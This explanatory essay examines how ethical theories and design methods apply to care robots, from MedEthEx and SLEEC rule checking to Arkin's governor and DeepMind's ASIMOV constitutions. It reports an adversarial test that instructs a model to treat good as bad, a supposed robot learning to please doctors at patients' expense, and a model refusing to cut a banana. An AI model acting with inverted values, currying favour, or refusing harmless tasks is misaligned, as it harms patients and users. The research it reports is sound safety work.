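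Lucas and Comstock expect HedonMed to agree with the Andersons' robot at first and diverge later. HedonMed counts autonomy only as part of a patient's welfare, so on rare occasions it would override even a fully autonomous refusal. They also describe the Andersons' robot as adding up its duty scores. If it really did, it too would overrule the religious patient who refuses the antibiotic.

Lucas and Comstock want patients to be sure that a care robot puts their welfare first, but HedonMed follows a theory that gives everyone's welfare equal weight. In their example, Paul must bear a tolerable pain because Peter will die without the same medicine. Paul might accept that, but he has less reason to trust a robot that would report him so that his daughter sleeps better. HedonMed would also avoid decisions so unpopular that people would switch it off. This would keep it close to accepted practice,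 but it could also learn to please doctors even when doing so harms a patient.

### What a good nurse would do

Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, starts from good character. A designer would specify traits such as patience, honesty and kindness, and supply many examples of how good nurses behave. The robot would need to notice what such a nurse notices, such as the man wincing when he swallows or always being irritable before breakfast. It might let him skip the vitamin. With the dangerous drug, it might ask what is wrong with the tablet, tell him frankly what could happen, and come back after he has eaten, but it would not hide the tablet in his porridge.

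This is closer to good nursing than a table of scores is. But good nurses differ, and a robot cannot work out from a record of their actions which nurse to copy, or why one of them gave up after the second refusal. Aristotle also thought that a virtuous person acts for the right reasons and with the right feelings, and a robot that imitates kindness has neither. It may make more sense to ask for virtue in the robot's makers, for example by asking whether an honest company would advertise the robot as caring.

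### Relationships and capabilities

Care ethics, which the psychologist Carol Gilligan developed as a critique of theories centred on justice, judges conduct by how well people attend to one another's needs within particular relationships. As Londoño and colleagues explain, the ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe applies this to robots by arguing that care is more than a set of tasks, which means a robot that delivers every dose on time can still make care worse.

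A designer who accepts this has to specify who remains responsible for the man and which human contact the robot must not replace. The robot would need to recognise changes in his mood and know who visits him. If a nurse used to bring the tablet and stay for a chat, he may be refusing the robot rather than the medicine. The robot should then tell somebody who knows him, and let him know it is doing so, even if he has only refused a vitamin for the third day in a row. If he refuses the dangerous drug, it should tell them at once. But care ethics gives less guidance when the relationship itself is the problem, as when a daughter controls her father's every move. It also doesn't easily settle which of two strangers a robot should help first when both need it.

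The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's version of the capability approach holds that everyone is owed a real opportunity to have what a dignified life requires, including health, bodily integrity and control over one's surroundings. A designer would set a minimum for each capability that the robot affects. The robot would have to find out whether the man can open the packet, read the label and swallow a tablet of that size, as well as whether he takes it. If he can do these things but would rather not take a vitamin, he has the capability and the robot can leave him alone. If he cannot swallow the tablet, the robot should get him help, perhaps a liquid version.

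The case of the dangerous drug is harder because a stroke could permanently destroy his control over his own life, but overruling him takes away some of that control now. The approach includes both health and control in its minimum but does not rank them when they conflict.

### Program the theory or learn from cases?

In *Artificial morality* (2005), Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach distinguished top-down, bottom-up and hybrid strategies for making machines act as if they were moral agents. They noted that each strategy has its own criteria for success.

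A top-down designer programs an ethical theory directly into the machine. Jeremy and the rules of Hooker and Kim are top-down, as is HedonMed except for its first values, which were set by expert judgements. This approach needs a theory precise enough to compute and a robot that can gather the facts the theory applies to. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* argues in its favour that people can predict what the machine will do and inspect how it decided. It also discusses a "technical manual objection", which draws on the philosopher Julia Annas's doubt that acting well is like following a manual that anyone could apply, whatever their character. In practice, top-down robots fail when two rules conflict, when nobody foresaw the situation, or when there are too many consequences to calculate.

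Bottom-up designers let the machine learn from experience or examples, through machine learning or even artificial evolution, according to a review of Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Marcello Guarini, for example, trained a neural network to classify cases of killing and letting die as acceptable or unacceptable. Bottom-up design suits virtue ethics, because people acquire virtues through practice, and care ethics, because its proponents distrust universal rules.

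The strategy needs many examples with trustworthy answers. Susan Anderson would take them from ethicists because, she told the Great Bend Tribune, ordinary people's behaviour is "a pretty bad record". A robot can learn the wrong lesson even from good examples. If the nurses in the training data mostly pressed patients who were still in pyjamas, it might learn to press people in pyjamas, and its makers might struggle to find out why.

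MedEthEx is a hybrid, in which the designers chose the duties and the program learned how to balance them. The capability approach also suits a hybrid, in which designers would fix the list of capabilities and the robot would learn to recognise what a person can do. A hybrid needs a good list and cases with agreed answers, and it fails if the list leaves something out.

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that can expose such gaps. Suppose ethicists say that the robot may report a refusal to the man's doctor but not to his neighbour, and both cases have the same scores. The program detects a contradiction, and the ethicists have to refine the scale or add a feature, such as privacy. But the program can find a gap only if somebody thinks of the two cases that reveal it.

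Anderson and Anderson also put 28 questions to five ethicists to test principles that GenEth had learned. Their answers matched the program's 123 times out of 140, or 88%. This is weaker evidence than the figure suggests, because 60% of the questions came from the training cases and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who always agreed with the program. The other four agreed 95 times out of 112, or 85%. They disagreed with it most about whether a health worker should try again after a refusal, which is the dilemma MedEthEx had learned from. They agreed with it more about medication reminders.

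*Can we program or train robots to be good?* (Sharkey, 2020) reviewed several such systems, including MedEthEx, and found that they work only in narrowly constrained domains. Sharkey sees some value in further research but thinks it more responsible to keep robots out of situations that demand moral competence. A hospital could follow her advice by letting a robot deliver tablets and having nurses respond when patients refuse them. Her advice is harder to follow in the home of a man who lives alone, because he could die if the robot doesn't report his refusal.

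### When nobody knows which theory is right

Suppose a designer finds several theories plausible, and gives a duty-based theory a 40% chance of being right, consequentialism 35% and care ethics 25%. The man has refused a drug that is dangerous to miss, and seems clear about what he wants. She scores each action out of 10 for how good it would be under each theory, and counts 5 or more as acceptable. The scores are invented, and her duty-based theory is milder than the MedEthEx rule because it allows one more question.

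| Action | Duty-based (40%) | Consequentialist (35%) | Care ethics (25%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | 10 | 1 | 2 | 4.85 |
| Ask once more | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5.90 |
| Notify the doctor | 3 | 10 | 8 | 6.70 |

Three reasonable ways of handling her doubt lead the robot to act differently. If she follows the most likely theory, the robot leaves him alone. If she weighs the theories by how likely she thinks they are, it notifies the doctor. If she permits only what all three theories allow, it asks once more.

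Following the likeliest theory is simple, but it ignores the 60% chance that the theory is wrong. The result also depends on how she counts theories. If she splits the duty-based view equally between Ross and Kant, each gets 20%. Consequentialism then becomes the likeliest theory and the robot notifies the doctor, even though she has not changed her mind.

Weighing by likelihood uses all her beliefs, and the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defended a version of it in their 2020 book *Moral Uncertainty*. But it requires a common scale, and neither Ross nor Bentham says how many units of lost pleasure equal one breach of autonomy. Different guesses can change the result. If notifying scored 0 instead of 3 on the duty-based theory, its average would fall to 5.5, and asking once more would have the highest average.

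The most cautious policy is to permit only actions that every theory accepts. This resembles the Andersons' wish to let machines decide only where ethicists agree. However, it can leave the robot with no permitted action. If the duty-based theory also forbade asking another question, no action in the table would be acceptable to all three theories, and the man would still be without his drug.

Sometimes a designer can change the options instead of choosing among the theories. Hooker and Kim's point about consent suggests one way to do this. If, on an ordinary day, the man agreed that the robot should call his doctor whenever he misses a dose that is dangerous to skip, notifying might score 8 instead of 3 on the duty-based theory. It would then be acceptable under all three theories, and its average would rise to 8.7. But he must be free to withdraw his consent, so the robot would still have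 to judge whether he has changed his mind or is just having a bad morning.

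## How are values turned into design requirements?

After deciding that a robot should respect a person's refusal, a designer still has to specify for the programmer how the robot should behave. Philosophers and engineers have developed several methods for turning a value such as autonomy into a specification.

### From value to norm to requirement

The simplest tool is the values hierarchy, which Ibo van de Poel proposed in 2013. It has values at the top, norms for a particular setting in the middle, and design requirements specific enough to build and test at the bottom. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) reports his example of housing for hens. The value is animal welfare, and one norm is that a hen should have enough living space. The requirements are at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen, and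 a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65% of the area.

A designer can also work upwards by asking what each requirement is for. This is a useful check because a cage could meet the requirement of 450 square centimetres, which is less than three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper, while doing little for the hen.

Designers also have to decide what a value means before they can turn it into requirements. In *Design for values* (2024), Van de Poel distinguishes three conceptions of privacy. If privacy is secrecy, a device should collect as little data as possible and delete it soon. If privacy is control, people must be able to choose who receives their data and change that choice later. If privacy is "contextual integrity", data should go only where the norms of the setting allow, so a doctor may see a patient's medical record but the patient's employer may not.

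For the robot that reminds a man to take his tablets, privacy and autonomy might lead to these requirements:

| Value | Norm | Design requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy as secrecy | Keep nothing that the reminder doesn't need | Delete camera images within one minute of checking whether he took the tablet | Run 100 reminders, then search the memory for images |
| Privacy as control | Tell others only what he has agreed to | Report missed doses only to people on a list that he can change at any time | Take his daughter off the list, miss a dose, and check that she receives nothing |
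| Autonomy | Accept a clear refusal | After a refusal, ask at most once more about that dose | Have 50 people refuse in their own words, and count the reminders |

Another designer could start from the same values and write different requirements. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European project on farming technology, notes that the steps between the levels are not deductive. Its requirements for autonomy are that a system should always show people their options, inform them about each one, and set out the pros and cons. A robot that fell silent after two refusals would fail these requirements if it had never told the man what skipping the tablet could do to him.

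Van de Poel describes four ways to handle conflicts between requirements. Designers can put the values on a common scale and look for the best total, or set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets them all. They can also specify a value differently. For example, if privacy means control over personal information rather than secrecy, a report to the doctor doesn't breach it when the man has agreed to the report. Or they can invent something that avoids the conflict, such as a pillbox that detects a missing tablet by weight, so that the robot needs no camera.

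### Value-sensitive design

The hierarchy is little help to a designer who starts from the wrong values. Value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed for computer systems, is a method for finding the right ones. Designers who use it move back and forth between three kinds of investigation.

In the conceptual investigation, the designers work out whom the technology will affect and what the relevant values mean. The people affected include indirect stakeholders, who never use the device, as well as direct ones. For the medicine robot, the man and his doctor are direct stakeholders, and a visitor its camera films is an indirect one. In the empirical investigation, the designers interview, observe or survey these people. In the technical investigation, they examine how the technology's features support or obstruct the values, for example by comparing the camera with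 the pillbox.

Zhong and Schmiedel used this approach in their nursing-home study of a robot that walks residents to therapy. They divided the robot's job into six tasks, gave each interviewee 14 cards, each with the definition of one value, and asked for the three most important values for each task. They also asked open questions and showed residents a real robot, which produced eight values that were not on the cards, including collaboration and individuality. Some answers were already nearly design requirements. For example, residents wanted the robot to overtake them on the left, adjust its speed and give a signal, because a fright could make them fall.

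The study also suggests that designers should not judge a value's importance only by how often participants mention it. Participants mentioned competence most often, and autonomy ranked much lower. Yet every group wanted residents to make the final decision about refusing therapy. People may talk less about what they take for granted than about what they fear the robot will do badly.

Friedman and David Hendry list 17 techniques for such work, according to Van de Poel. One sorts proposed features into "value flows", which most stakeholders want, and "value dams", which some strongly oppose. Designers should usually include the flows and avoid the dams. This protects a minority better than a majority vote does, since a few residents who strongly object to a camera in the bedroom can keep it out.

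### A robot that lifts patients

Aimee van Wynsberghe adapted value-sensitive design for use in care. KIVI's *Care Centered Value Sensitive Design*, a set of her slides, lists five things for a designer to examine: the context, such as a hospital or a home; the practice, such as lifting or feeding; the people involved; whether the robot assists, enhances or replaces a carer; and how four moral elements appear in the practice. These elements, which come from the political theorist Joan Tronto, are attentiveness, responsibility, competence and reciprocity between carer and patient.

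Lifting a patient out of bed shows what considering values adds to a technical description of a task. In *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015) point out that an engineer could describe the task as safely raising someone at a certain angle, speed and force, and lowering her into a wheelchair. But lifting is also a moment when a vulnerable patient learns to trust her carer, and she may need that trust later to be honest about her symptoms or to take her medicine.

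The two descriptions lead to different machines. In earlier work, van Wynsberghe compared a robot that lifts patients by itself with a powered suit that a nurse wears. Both can protect the nurse's back, but only the suit keeps her face to face with the patient and in charge of the lift. A design team that had listed only angles and forces would have had no reason to prefer the suit.

The suit does need a nurse to wear it, and a ward that is short of nurses may have to choose between the autonomous robot and leaving patients in bed. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe distinguish the parts of an activity that serve an external goal from those done for their own sake, and think it permissible to delegate the former to robots with care. This suggests that the medicine robot could keep track of the time and fetch the tablet, while a person deals with a refusal. The University of Twente's *designing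 robots with care* gives a simpler reason for that division, which is that a robot cannot persuade a patient to change their mind. Language models have weakened this reason, but a robot that can persuade patients is not necessarily a good substitute for the nurse.

### Looking for ethical hazards

BS 8611, the British guide to the ethical design of robots, extends engineers' usual assessment of physical risks to ethical ones, such as loss of trust. As Winfield and Winkle (2020) explain in *RoboTed*, the guide defines an ethical harm as anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being. An ethical hazard is a possible source of such harm, and an ethical risk is how likely the harm is, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard. The 2016 edition listed 20 hazards, with advice on reducing each risk and on checking that the measures work.

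Winfield and Winkle tried the method on an imaginary robot teddy bear that tells stories, recognises its owner's face and lets parents watch and listen remotely. A child might play with it obsessively, so they suggested that the bear should sometimes need to sleep. She might believe that it loves her, so its software should avoid language that suggests feelings. They saw a high risk that parents would come to rely on the bear as a childminder, and concluded that the designers should remove that function.

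For the medicine robot, part of an assessment might look like this:

| Hazard | Risk | Mitigation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced trust | His daughter visits less because she assumes the robot would notice if he were ill | Tell the family plainly what the robot cannot detect | After three months, ask them what they think it detects |
| Dependence | He stops keeping track of his own medicines | Ask him which tablet is due before telling him | Compare what he can remember before and after a month's use |
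| Deception | He takes a tablet he doesn't want because he thinks the robot is worried about him | Remove phrases that express worry or disappointment | Ask users why they complied |

A team can assess only the hazards it thinks of. *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) borrows a technique from safety engineering to help teams think of more. Participants take one of the robot's functions and ask what would happen if it differed from what the user expects, using seven guide words: more, less, early, late, opposite, in addition and never. The researchers applied some of these words to Ari, a humanoid robot that watches for signs of loneliness and offers to set up a video call. They recorded 21 hazards, including two that BS 8611 did not fully cover. One was that a user may begin to doubt her own feelings if Ari wrongly judges her to be bored or lonely.

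Menon and colleagues also gave Ari a medicine reminder but did not have time to analyse it. One hazard, suggested by the guide word "late", is that the man may take a second tablet if the reminder comes after he has already taken his tablet.

BSI, the British standards body, revised BS 8611 in 2023 because, it said, new types of robot had raised new ethical issues since 2016. The revision updated the table of hazards and two clauses, which in the 2016 edition covered ethical guidelines and measures, and verification and validation (SAI Global, *BS 8611:2016*, 2016). According to BSI (2023), the guide covers a robot's whole life cycle and is for managers, operators and system integrators as well as designers. It remains guidance, so it can help companies find hazards but does not require them to act.

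### The processes of IEEE 7000

IEEE 7000-2021, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, tells an organisation how to handle values throughout a design project. It applies to systems in general, including robots, and sets out five processes:

1. Describe how the system will work, where people will use it and whom it will affect.
2. Find out which values are at stake and rank them.
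3. Turn the values into requirements, and record which value each requirement serves.
4. Design the system to reduce the risk of violating those requirements.
5. Throughout the project, keep records and share relevant information with stakeholders.

In the second process, the team considers the system using several ethical theories, asking about benefits and harms, effects on people's character, and duties. For the medicine robot, asking about benefits and harms might bring up strokes, asking about character might bring up whether the man will become passive, and asking about duties might bring up whether the company may report him without his consent. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* provides some evidence for using more than one theory, concluding that different theories encourage people to see different things in the same technology.

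The third process gives the standard much of its practical value. If a manager wants to drop the one-minute limit on keeping images, she can see from the record that this would weaken privacy as well as save a programmer's time. But the organisation does its own ranking, and an organisation that put its costs first could produce equally thorough records.

### Rules that a computer can check

A project may have hundreds of requirements from lawyers, nurses, engineers and patients, and nobody can see at a glance whether a robot could obey them all. SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules make this question precise enough for software to answer. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes how to write and check these rules.

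The team first lists what the robot can detect and do. It then looks for a "proxy" for each principle, something definite that can stand in for it. A person's assent, for instance, can stand in for autonomy if the robot can ask for it and recognise the answer. Each rule has the form "when this happens, then do that", with an optional time limit and optional exceptions that begin with "unless". Two rules for the medicine robot might be:

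- **M1:** when DoseOverdue and highRisk then NotifyDoctor within 30 minutes
- **M2:** when DoseRefused then NotifyDoctor within 60 minutes, unless (not consentsToReport) then not NotifyDoctor within 120 minutes

The last part of M2 bans any report for two hours if the man objects to one, which gives him time to change his mind. Each rule seems sensible alone. Suppose he refuses a heart drug at 9:00 and objects to a report. M2 forbids the robot to contact his doctor before 11:00. The dose becomes overdue at 9:15, and M1 requires the robot to contact the doctor by 9:45, so the robot cannot obey both rules.

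A few trials could easily miss this conflict, which arises only when the dose becomes overdue less than 90 minutes after the refusal. If the dose became overdue at 10:40, the robot could wait until 11:00 and still meet M1's deadline of 11:10.

Software can find the conflict without waiting for a test to trigger it by chance. One tool, SLEEC-TK, translates each rule into a mathematical description of the sequences of events it allows, including an event for each tick of the clock. A program called a model checker then searches the combinations for a situation in which two rules leave the robot no permitted way to continue. Another tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates the whole set of rules into logic and searches for a course of events that satisfies all of them. If none exists, it produces a proof of this and uses the proof to identify the rules responsible.

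Calinescu and colleagues apply both tools to a home-care robot. One rule required it to call for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another required it to call within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, but banned the call for four minutes if the person did not assent. If the alarm sounded a minute after the fall, the robot would have to call by the third minute but could not call until the fourth. Shortening the ban to one minute removed the conflict.

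The second tool found a worse problem. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the rules would have stopped the robot from calling for help when it was most needed. The researchers limited the ban to responsive people, so the robot also needed a way to tell whether someone was responsive. M2 has the same flaw, because a man who has collapsed has not consented to a report either.

Exceptions to exceptions need particular care. In an example from *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026), a care robot opens the curtains when the user asks, unless she is undressed, unless she is highly distressed, in which case it opens them anyway. In everyday logic "unless" can mean "or", but that reading leads to inconsistencies once a rule has several exceptions. In the language that Calinescu and colleagues use, the outermost exception that applies takes priority, here the user's distress, so whoever orders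 the exceptions is also ranking values.

The tools cannot do this ranking, because they would accept either of two changes that make the rules consistent. One is to cut M2's ban to 20 minutes, but the robot would then report the man against his wishes, only a little later. The other is to add a consent exception to M1, but the robot would then keep quiet while he risked a stroke.

Engineers can also check a model of the robot's design against the rules before they build it. In another example from Calinescu and colleagues, a design let the robot finish fetching ingredients before it dealt with an emergency. The checking tool produced a sequence of events in which someone fell and the robot took five minutes to call for help, one minute too long. Whether the finished machine behaves like its model still depends on its sensors and on controls that work while it acts.

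### A patient who changes his mind

In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) tried to connect SLEEC rules to the reasons behind them. A rule alone doesn't record who wanted it or what the system would lose without it. They therefore began with a diagram of three kinds of goals: what the system is for, which values it must respect, and how it should adapt when circumstances change. They broke the goals down into tasks and extended LEGOS-SLEEC to translate the goals and tasks into rules automatically.

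Their case was a body sensor network, a set of wearable sensors that monitors a patient's vital signs and detects emergencies. It raises the same question as the example of the man who withdraws his consent to be reported, although it is not a robot. Patients could agree to full or partial monitoring and change their choice later. The tool found that if a patient switched to partial monitoring while the system was tracking him outdoors, one rule required the tracking to stop and another required it to continue.

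The researchers then held a negotiation session with two requirements experts and the engineer responsible for the system. The engineer said that switching off the sensors would undermine the system's main function. The participants agreed that the system would anonymise the data and transmit them differently, and they dropped the rule restricting outdoor tracking.

This successfully demonstrates that software can find a conflict of values and give people something definite to discuss, but the solution is more doubtful. A patient who asked for less tracking would still be wearing active sensors. Anonymous data may satisfy someone who understands privacy as secrecy, but not someone who understands it as control. Anonymity is also limited in a system that may have to send an ambulance to a particular person. Van de Poel warns that negotiated designs tend to reflect the views of the most powerful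 stakeholders, and the engineer was the only stakeholder in this session. No patient was there to say whether the compromise was acceptable.

The study covered one system and one session at the design stage. It did not test whether the revised rules work on real patients, whether the system follows them while it runs, or whether a team without the method would have found the same conflict.

### Do the methods make robots better?

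The evidence so far is mostly that these methods help people notice risks. In the EHAZOP study, all five participants thought they would probably have missed some hazards without the guide words, but they were also the paper's authors, as they acknowledge, and had reason to like their own method. Winfield and Winkle's teddy bear was imaginary, and they describe ethical risk assessment as a subjective process that works only if the team thinks critically and creatively.

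In *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) searched four databases for research on social robots in care, education and homes, and narrowed 2,079 records to 43 papers published between 2006 and 2023. They listed the values and concerns that the papers discussed, and two focus groups of experts in the ethics of technology reviewed the list. From this work they built the HRI Value Compass, a web tool that suggests values relevant to a planned robot and points to the research on them, and evaluated it in a pilot study.

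A list like this can help a designer notice values they have missed. The requirements for the medicine robot above came from privacy and autonomy alone, but several of the 43 papers discuss robots as substitutes for human company, which Abbo and colleagues classify under "connectedness". A designer who saw that entry might ask whether the robot would replace someone who used to bring the man his tablets. Still, the list reflects what researchers chose to write about, and 24 of the papers concerned healthcare. It is also not evidence that robots designed with its help treat people better.

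Hardly any research tests whether methods for turning values into design requirements work. Van de Poel, who supports these methods, finds few good examples of projects that addressed several values from start to finish and then had their results systematically evaluated. He also knows of no good way to validate that a design embodies the values its makers intended. A fair test would give the same brief to several teams, ask only some of them to use the method, and let people who had not chosen the method live with the robots for a few months. Until someone runs such a test, the main argument for the methods is that a hazard is easier to deal with once somebody has noticed it.

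### Which values are the right ones?

Critics have long objected that value-sensitive design has no normative basis. Designers who use it are supposed to find out what people value, but people value bad things as well as good ones. If residents of a nursing home did not want its robot to serve foreigners, a designer who only collected and specified values could turn that wish into a testable requirement.

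Van de Poel answers that designers should ask whether there are good reasons to pursue stakeholders' values, preferably by deliberating with others, rather than simply accept those values. This rules out the residents' wish, but part of the objection is still right, because the reasons have to come from outside the method. He adds that other critics say the method assumes too many universal values, and that designers working amid moral disagreement should not commit to a single theory.

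Some versions of value sensitive design include a moral standard. *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI* presents van Wynsberghe's care-centred method partly as a response to criticisms of the general approach, and her four moral elements specify what good care requires. Zhong and Schmiedel describe a method by Steven Umbrello and van de Poel that takes values to promote from the United Nations' development goals and values to respect from European ethics guidelines, then adds values specific to the setting. Designers who use either method have a reason to reject the discriminatory robot. They also inherit any flaws in the standard, and someone who rejects care ethics will not accept a design just because it displays reciprocity.

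The objection is therefore correct, but it is a reason to combine these methods with a moral argument, not to abandon them. A company that knows it must respect a patient's refusal still has to find out what counts as a refusal, and it can't work out from moral philosophy how many seconds to wait for an answer. The methods also make bad values easier to challenge. If a specification allows forty reminders a day, anyone who can read the hierarchy can question why it allows so many.

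Methods for building values into a design differ on whether they can conclude that a product should not be made. When van de Poel used the hen-housing example in a 2018 lecture on design for values, someone asked whether a designer who cares about animal welfare should refuse to design a battery cage. He agreed that the question matters morally but said that his approach does not cover it. In the process described by Calinescu and colleagues, the project is cancelled if stakeholders cannot agree on the rules or if the robot would be useless once it obeyed them, and they count this outcome as a success.

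## How can a robot be made to keep to moral limits as it acts?

Designers cannot foresee everything a robot will encounter in someone's home, so engineers have built mechanisms that check its choices while it works. Some block actions that break a rule, and others predict which action would do the least harm. More recently, developers have begun using large AI models to control robots and have tried giving these models moral rules in plain English.

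### Blocking forbidden actions

The best-known blocking mechanism is the ethical governor, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin designed for armed robots and tested in simulation with his colleagues. Before the robot can carry out an action proposed by its ordinary control program, the governor checks the action against a stored list of constraints, which Arkin took from the laws of war and the rules for a particular mission. The robot may use force only if a constraint requires it and none forbids it. The governor then estimates the harm to bystanders and compares it with a table of acceptable harm for targets of different importance.

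The same design would work in a home. Suppose the care robot's planning software proposes to phone the doctor because the man has refused his tablet. If one constraint forbids any report that he has not agreed to, the governor blocks the call. The governor does not work out an alternative, so if every proposal breaks some constraint, the robot does nothing. Doing nothing is usually safe for a robot with a gun, but the man could die if the care robot does nothing after he collapses.

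A governor also needs facts that a robot may be unable to establish. One rule of engagement from Kosovo allowed soldiers to fire at a person who was about to endanger life if there was no other way to stop him. To apply it, a robot would have to determine what the person intended and what else might stop him. The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised this difficulty in 2011. He also objected that the governor is really an ethical adviser, because the military can override it when the stakes are high.

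An override is sometimes justified, as when a nurse cancels a block that stops a robot from calling an ambulance. But if the people the constraints are meant to restrain can also cancel them, the governor protects others only as far as those people allow.

### Simulating each action first

Alan Winfield's "consequence engine" generates the actions open to a robot, simulates what each would do to the robot and to any person nearby, and scores the outcomes for danger. The robot then takes the action least dangerous for the person. If all of them are equally safe for the person, it considers its own safety.

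Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu tested this in 2014 with small wheeled robots, some of which stood in for humans. Part of the floor counted as a hole. In their example, a "human" is heading for the hole and the robot has four possible actions. Outcomes are scored 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to "human" |
|---|---|---|
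| Go ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Go ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

The robot moves ahead and to the right, because being bumped is better for the "human" than falling. This puts the robot in some danger, although two of the other actions would have kept it perfectly safe.

With a single "human" in danger, the method worked well. When two headed for the hole at once, the robot often switched back and forth between them, and in 14 of 33 trials both fell in. The robot kept repeating its simulations as everyone moved, and nothing in its program made it finish a rescue it had begun. If the two were in nearly equal danger, a small change in position could send it back towards the other. Ethicists spend a lot of effort on whom to save, but this robot mostly needed a rule for when to stop deciding. Choosing one of the two at random and sticking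 with that choice would probably have saved more of them.

The engine also depends on its predictions and its scores. Predicting where a wheeled robot will be in a few seconds is fairly easy, but predicting whether a third reminder will persuade a man or make him throw his tablets away is much harder. The programmers set the scores directly, whereas the Andersons' program had learned from cases how to balance its duties. If the programmers had scored a collision as 10, the robot would have had no reason to intervene.

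### Proving what a robot will choose

Trials show what a robot did in the situations tested. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues instead apply formal verification, which exhaustively checks a mathematical description of a program, to the part of the robot that makes decisions. The tools for SLEEC rules use the same method.

In a 2015 paper, Dennis and Fisher worked with Winfield to rewrite the decision-making part of a consequence engine in a language suited to such checks. In 2016, with Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster, they considered what a machine should do when every plan is bad in some way. In their approach, designers rank a set of ethical principles and label each plan with the principles it would break. If every plan breaks at least one, the machine chooses the plan whose violations are least serious.

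Suppose a pilotless aircraft is losing power and can come down on a crowded beach, on a greenhouse or in a lake. Its principles, in order of importance, are to avoid harming people, damaging other people's property and damaging itself, so it should choose the lake. A model checker can go through every combination of beliefs the aircraft might have about the three sites and prove that the aircraft never chooses a plan it believes to be worse than another available one.

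The proof covers only how the aircraft chooses given the information it has, so if its camera misses two swimmers, it can hit them without departing from the proven behaviour. The proof also doesn't show that the ranking is right. It does rule out one source of error, a choice that departs from the ranking, so an investigator can look for the fault in the sensors or in the ranking itself.

The method suits a small program whose beliefs and plans engineers can list. No one can yet do the same for a large neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers without labels such as "harms people".

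### Rules in plain English

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall that roboticists in 2009 gave a simple reason for not building Asimov's laws into robots: "they are in English". Large language models can follow instructions in English, so a developer can now write a robot constitution, a list of principles that the model receives with each request. The developer can also have the model judge, before the robot acts, whether the proposed action would violate the constitution.

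Such lists tend to have gaps when written by hand, so Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind had AI models generate rules from examples of danger. They started with ordinary pictures of homes and offices. One model suggested a dangerous change, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and another edited the picture. The first model then described a robot's job in that scene, proposed good and bad instructions, and wrote rules against the bad ones. One rule was never to point a running chainsaw at a living being.

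The researchers also had a model look for cases where a rule would give the wrong result and amend the rule. Asimov's first law, for instance, could stop a robot from performing a life-saving operation, because surgery injures the patient. The amended law lets the robot minimise harm instead.

The same process produced ASIMOV, a set of tests that check whether a model can recognise undesirable actions. The tests use the edited pictures, scenarios based on 338,265 injuries that American hospitals recorded in 2023, and moral dilemmas, some from science fiction. The evaluation set contains 2,273 instructions, and people judged about half of them. A model's score is the percentage of its yes-or-no answers that match the accepted ones, so random guessing would score about 50%.

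Sermanet and colleagues ran the tests in two ways. In the normal version, the model simply answered. In the adversarial version, they told it to treat good as bad and bad as good but to obey any constitution strictly, which imitates a model whose own values have gone wrong. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Constitution | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
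| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's three laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 rules, amended five times | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Most of the improvement in the headline result, from 58.6% to 84.3%, comes from the adversarial version. In normal use, the best overall constitution added only about four percentage points, and the 32 unamended rules did worse than no constitution. The adversarial comparison is also not quite fair, because a model without a constitution had to say whether an instruction was undesirable, which Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge is a vaguer question than whether it breaks a written rule. The results are stronger evidence that specific rules help when a model's own values are unreliable than that such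 rules make a good model much safer.

A written constitution should also let people inspect and change a robot's principles. That is an advantage over a neural network that nobody can read, but the constitution with the best average has almost 300,000 characters, about the length of a short novel, and few hospital managers would check it line by line. A hospital might reasonably prefer a version with 32 rules and 12,545 characters, which averaged 82.3%.

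Rules written in English still need interpretation. In live demonstrations, one model refused to approve cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile objects. It also objected to cutting an egg, which it classified as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues regard the banana refusal as a failure of common sense, but they think the egg objection raises a moral question on which people differ. They conclude that no constitution is perfect and that people should review and adapt each one before using it.

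Later versions of ASIMOV test more of what a robot has to do. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, describes ASIMOV-2.0, which tests whether models can identify physical risks, such as lifting a box that may be too heavy or handing a child hot coffee. It also includes videos of accidents, in which the model must pick the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury. Google DeepMind (2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic in July, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe steps, can tell if a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain.

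### What models do with a body

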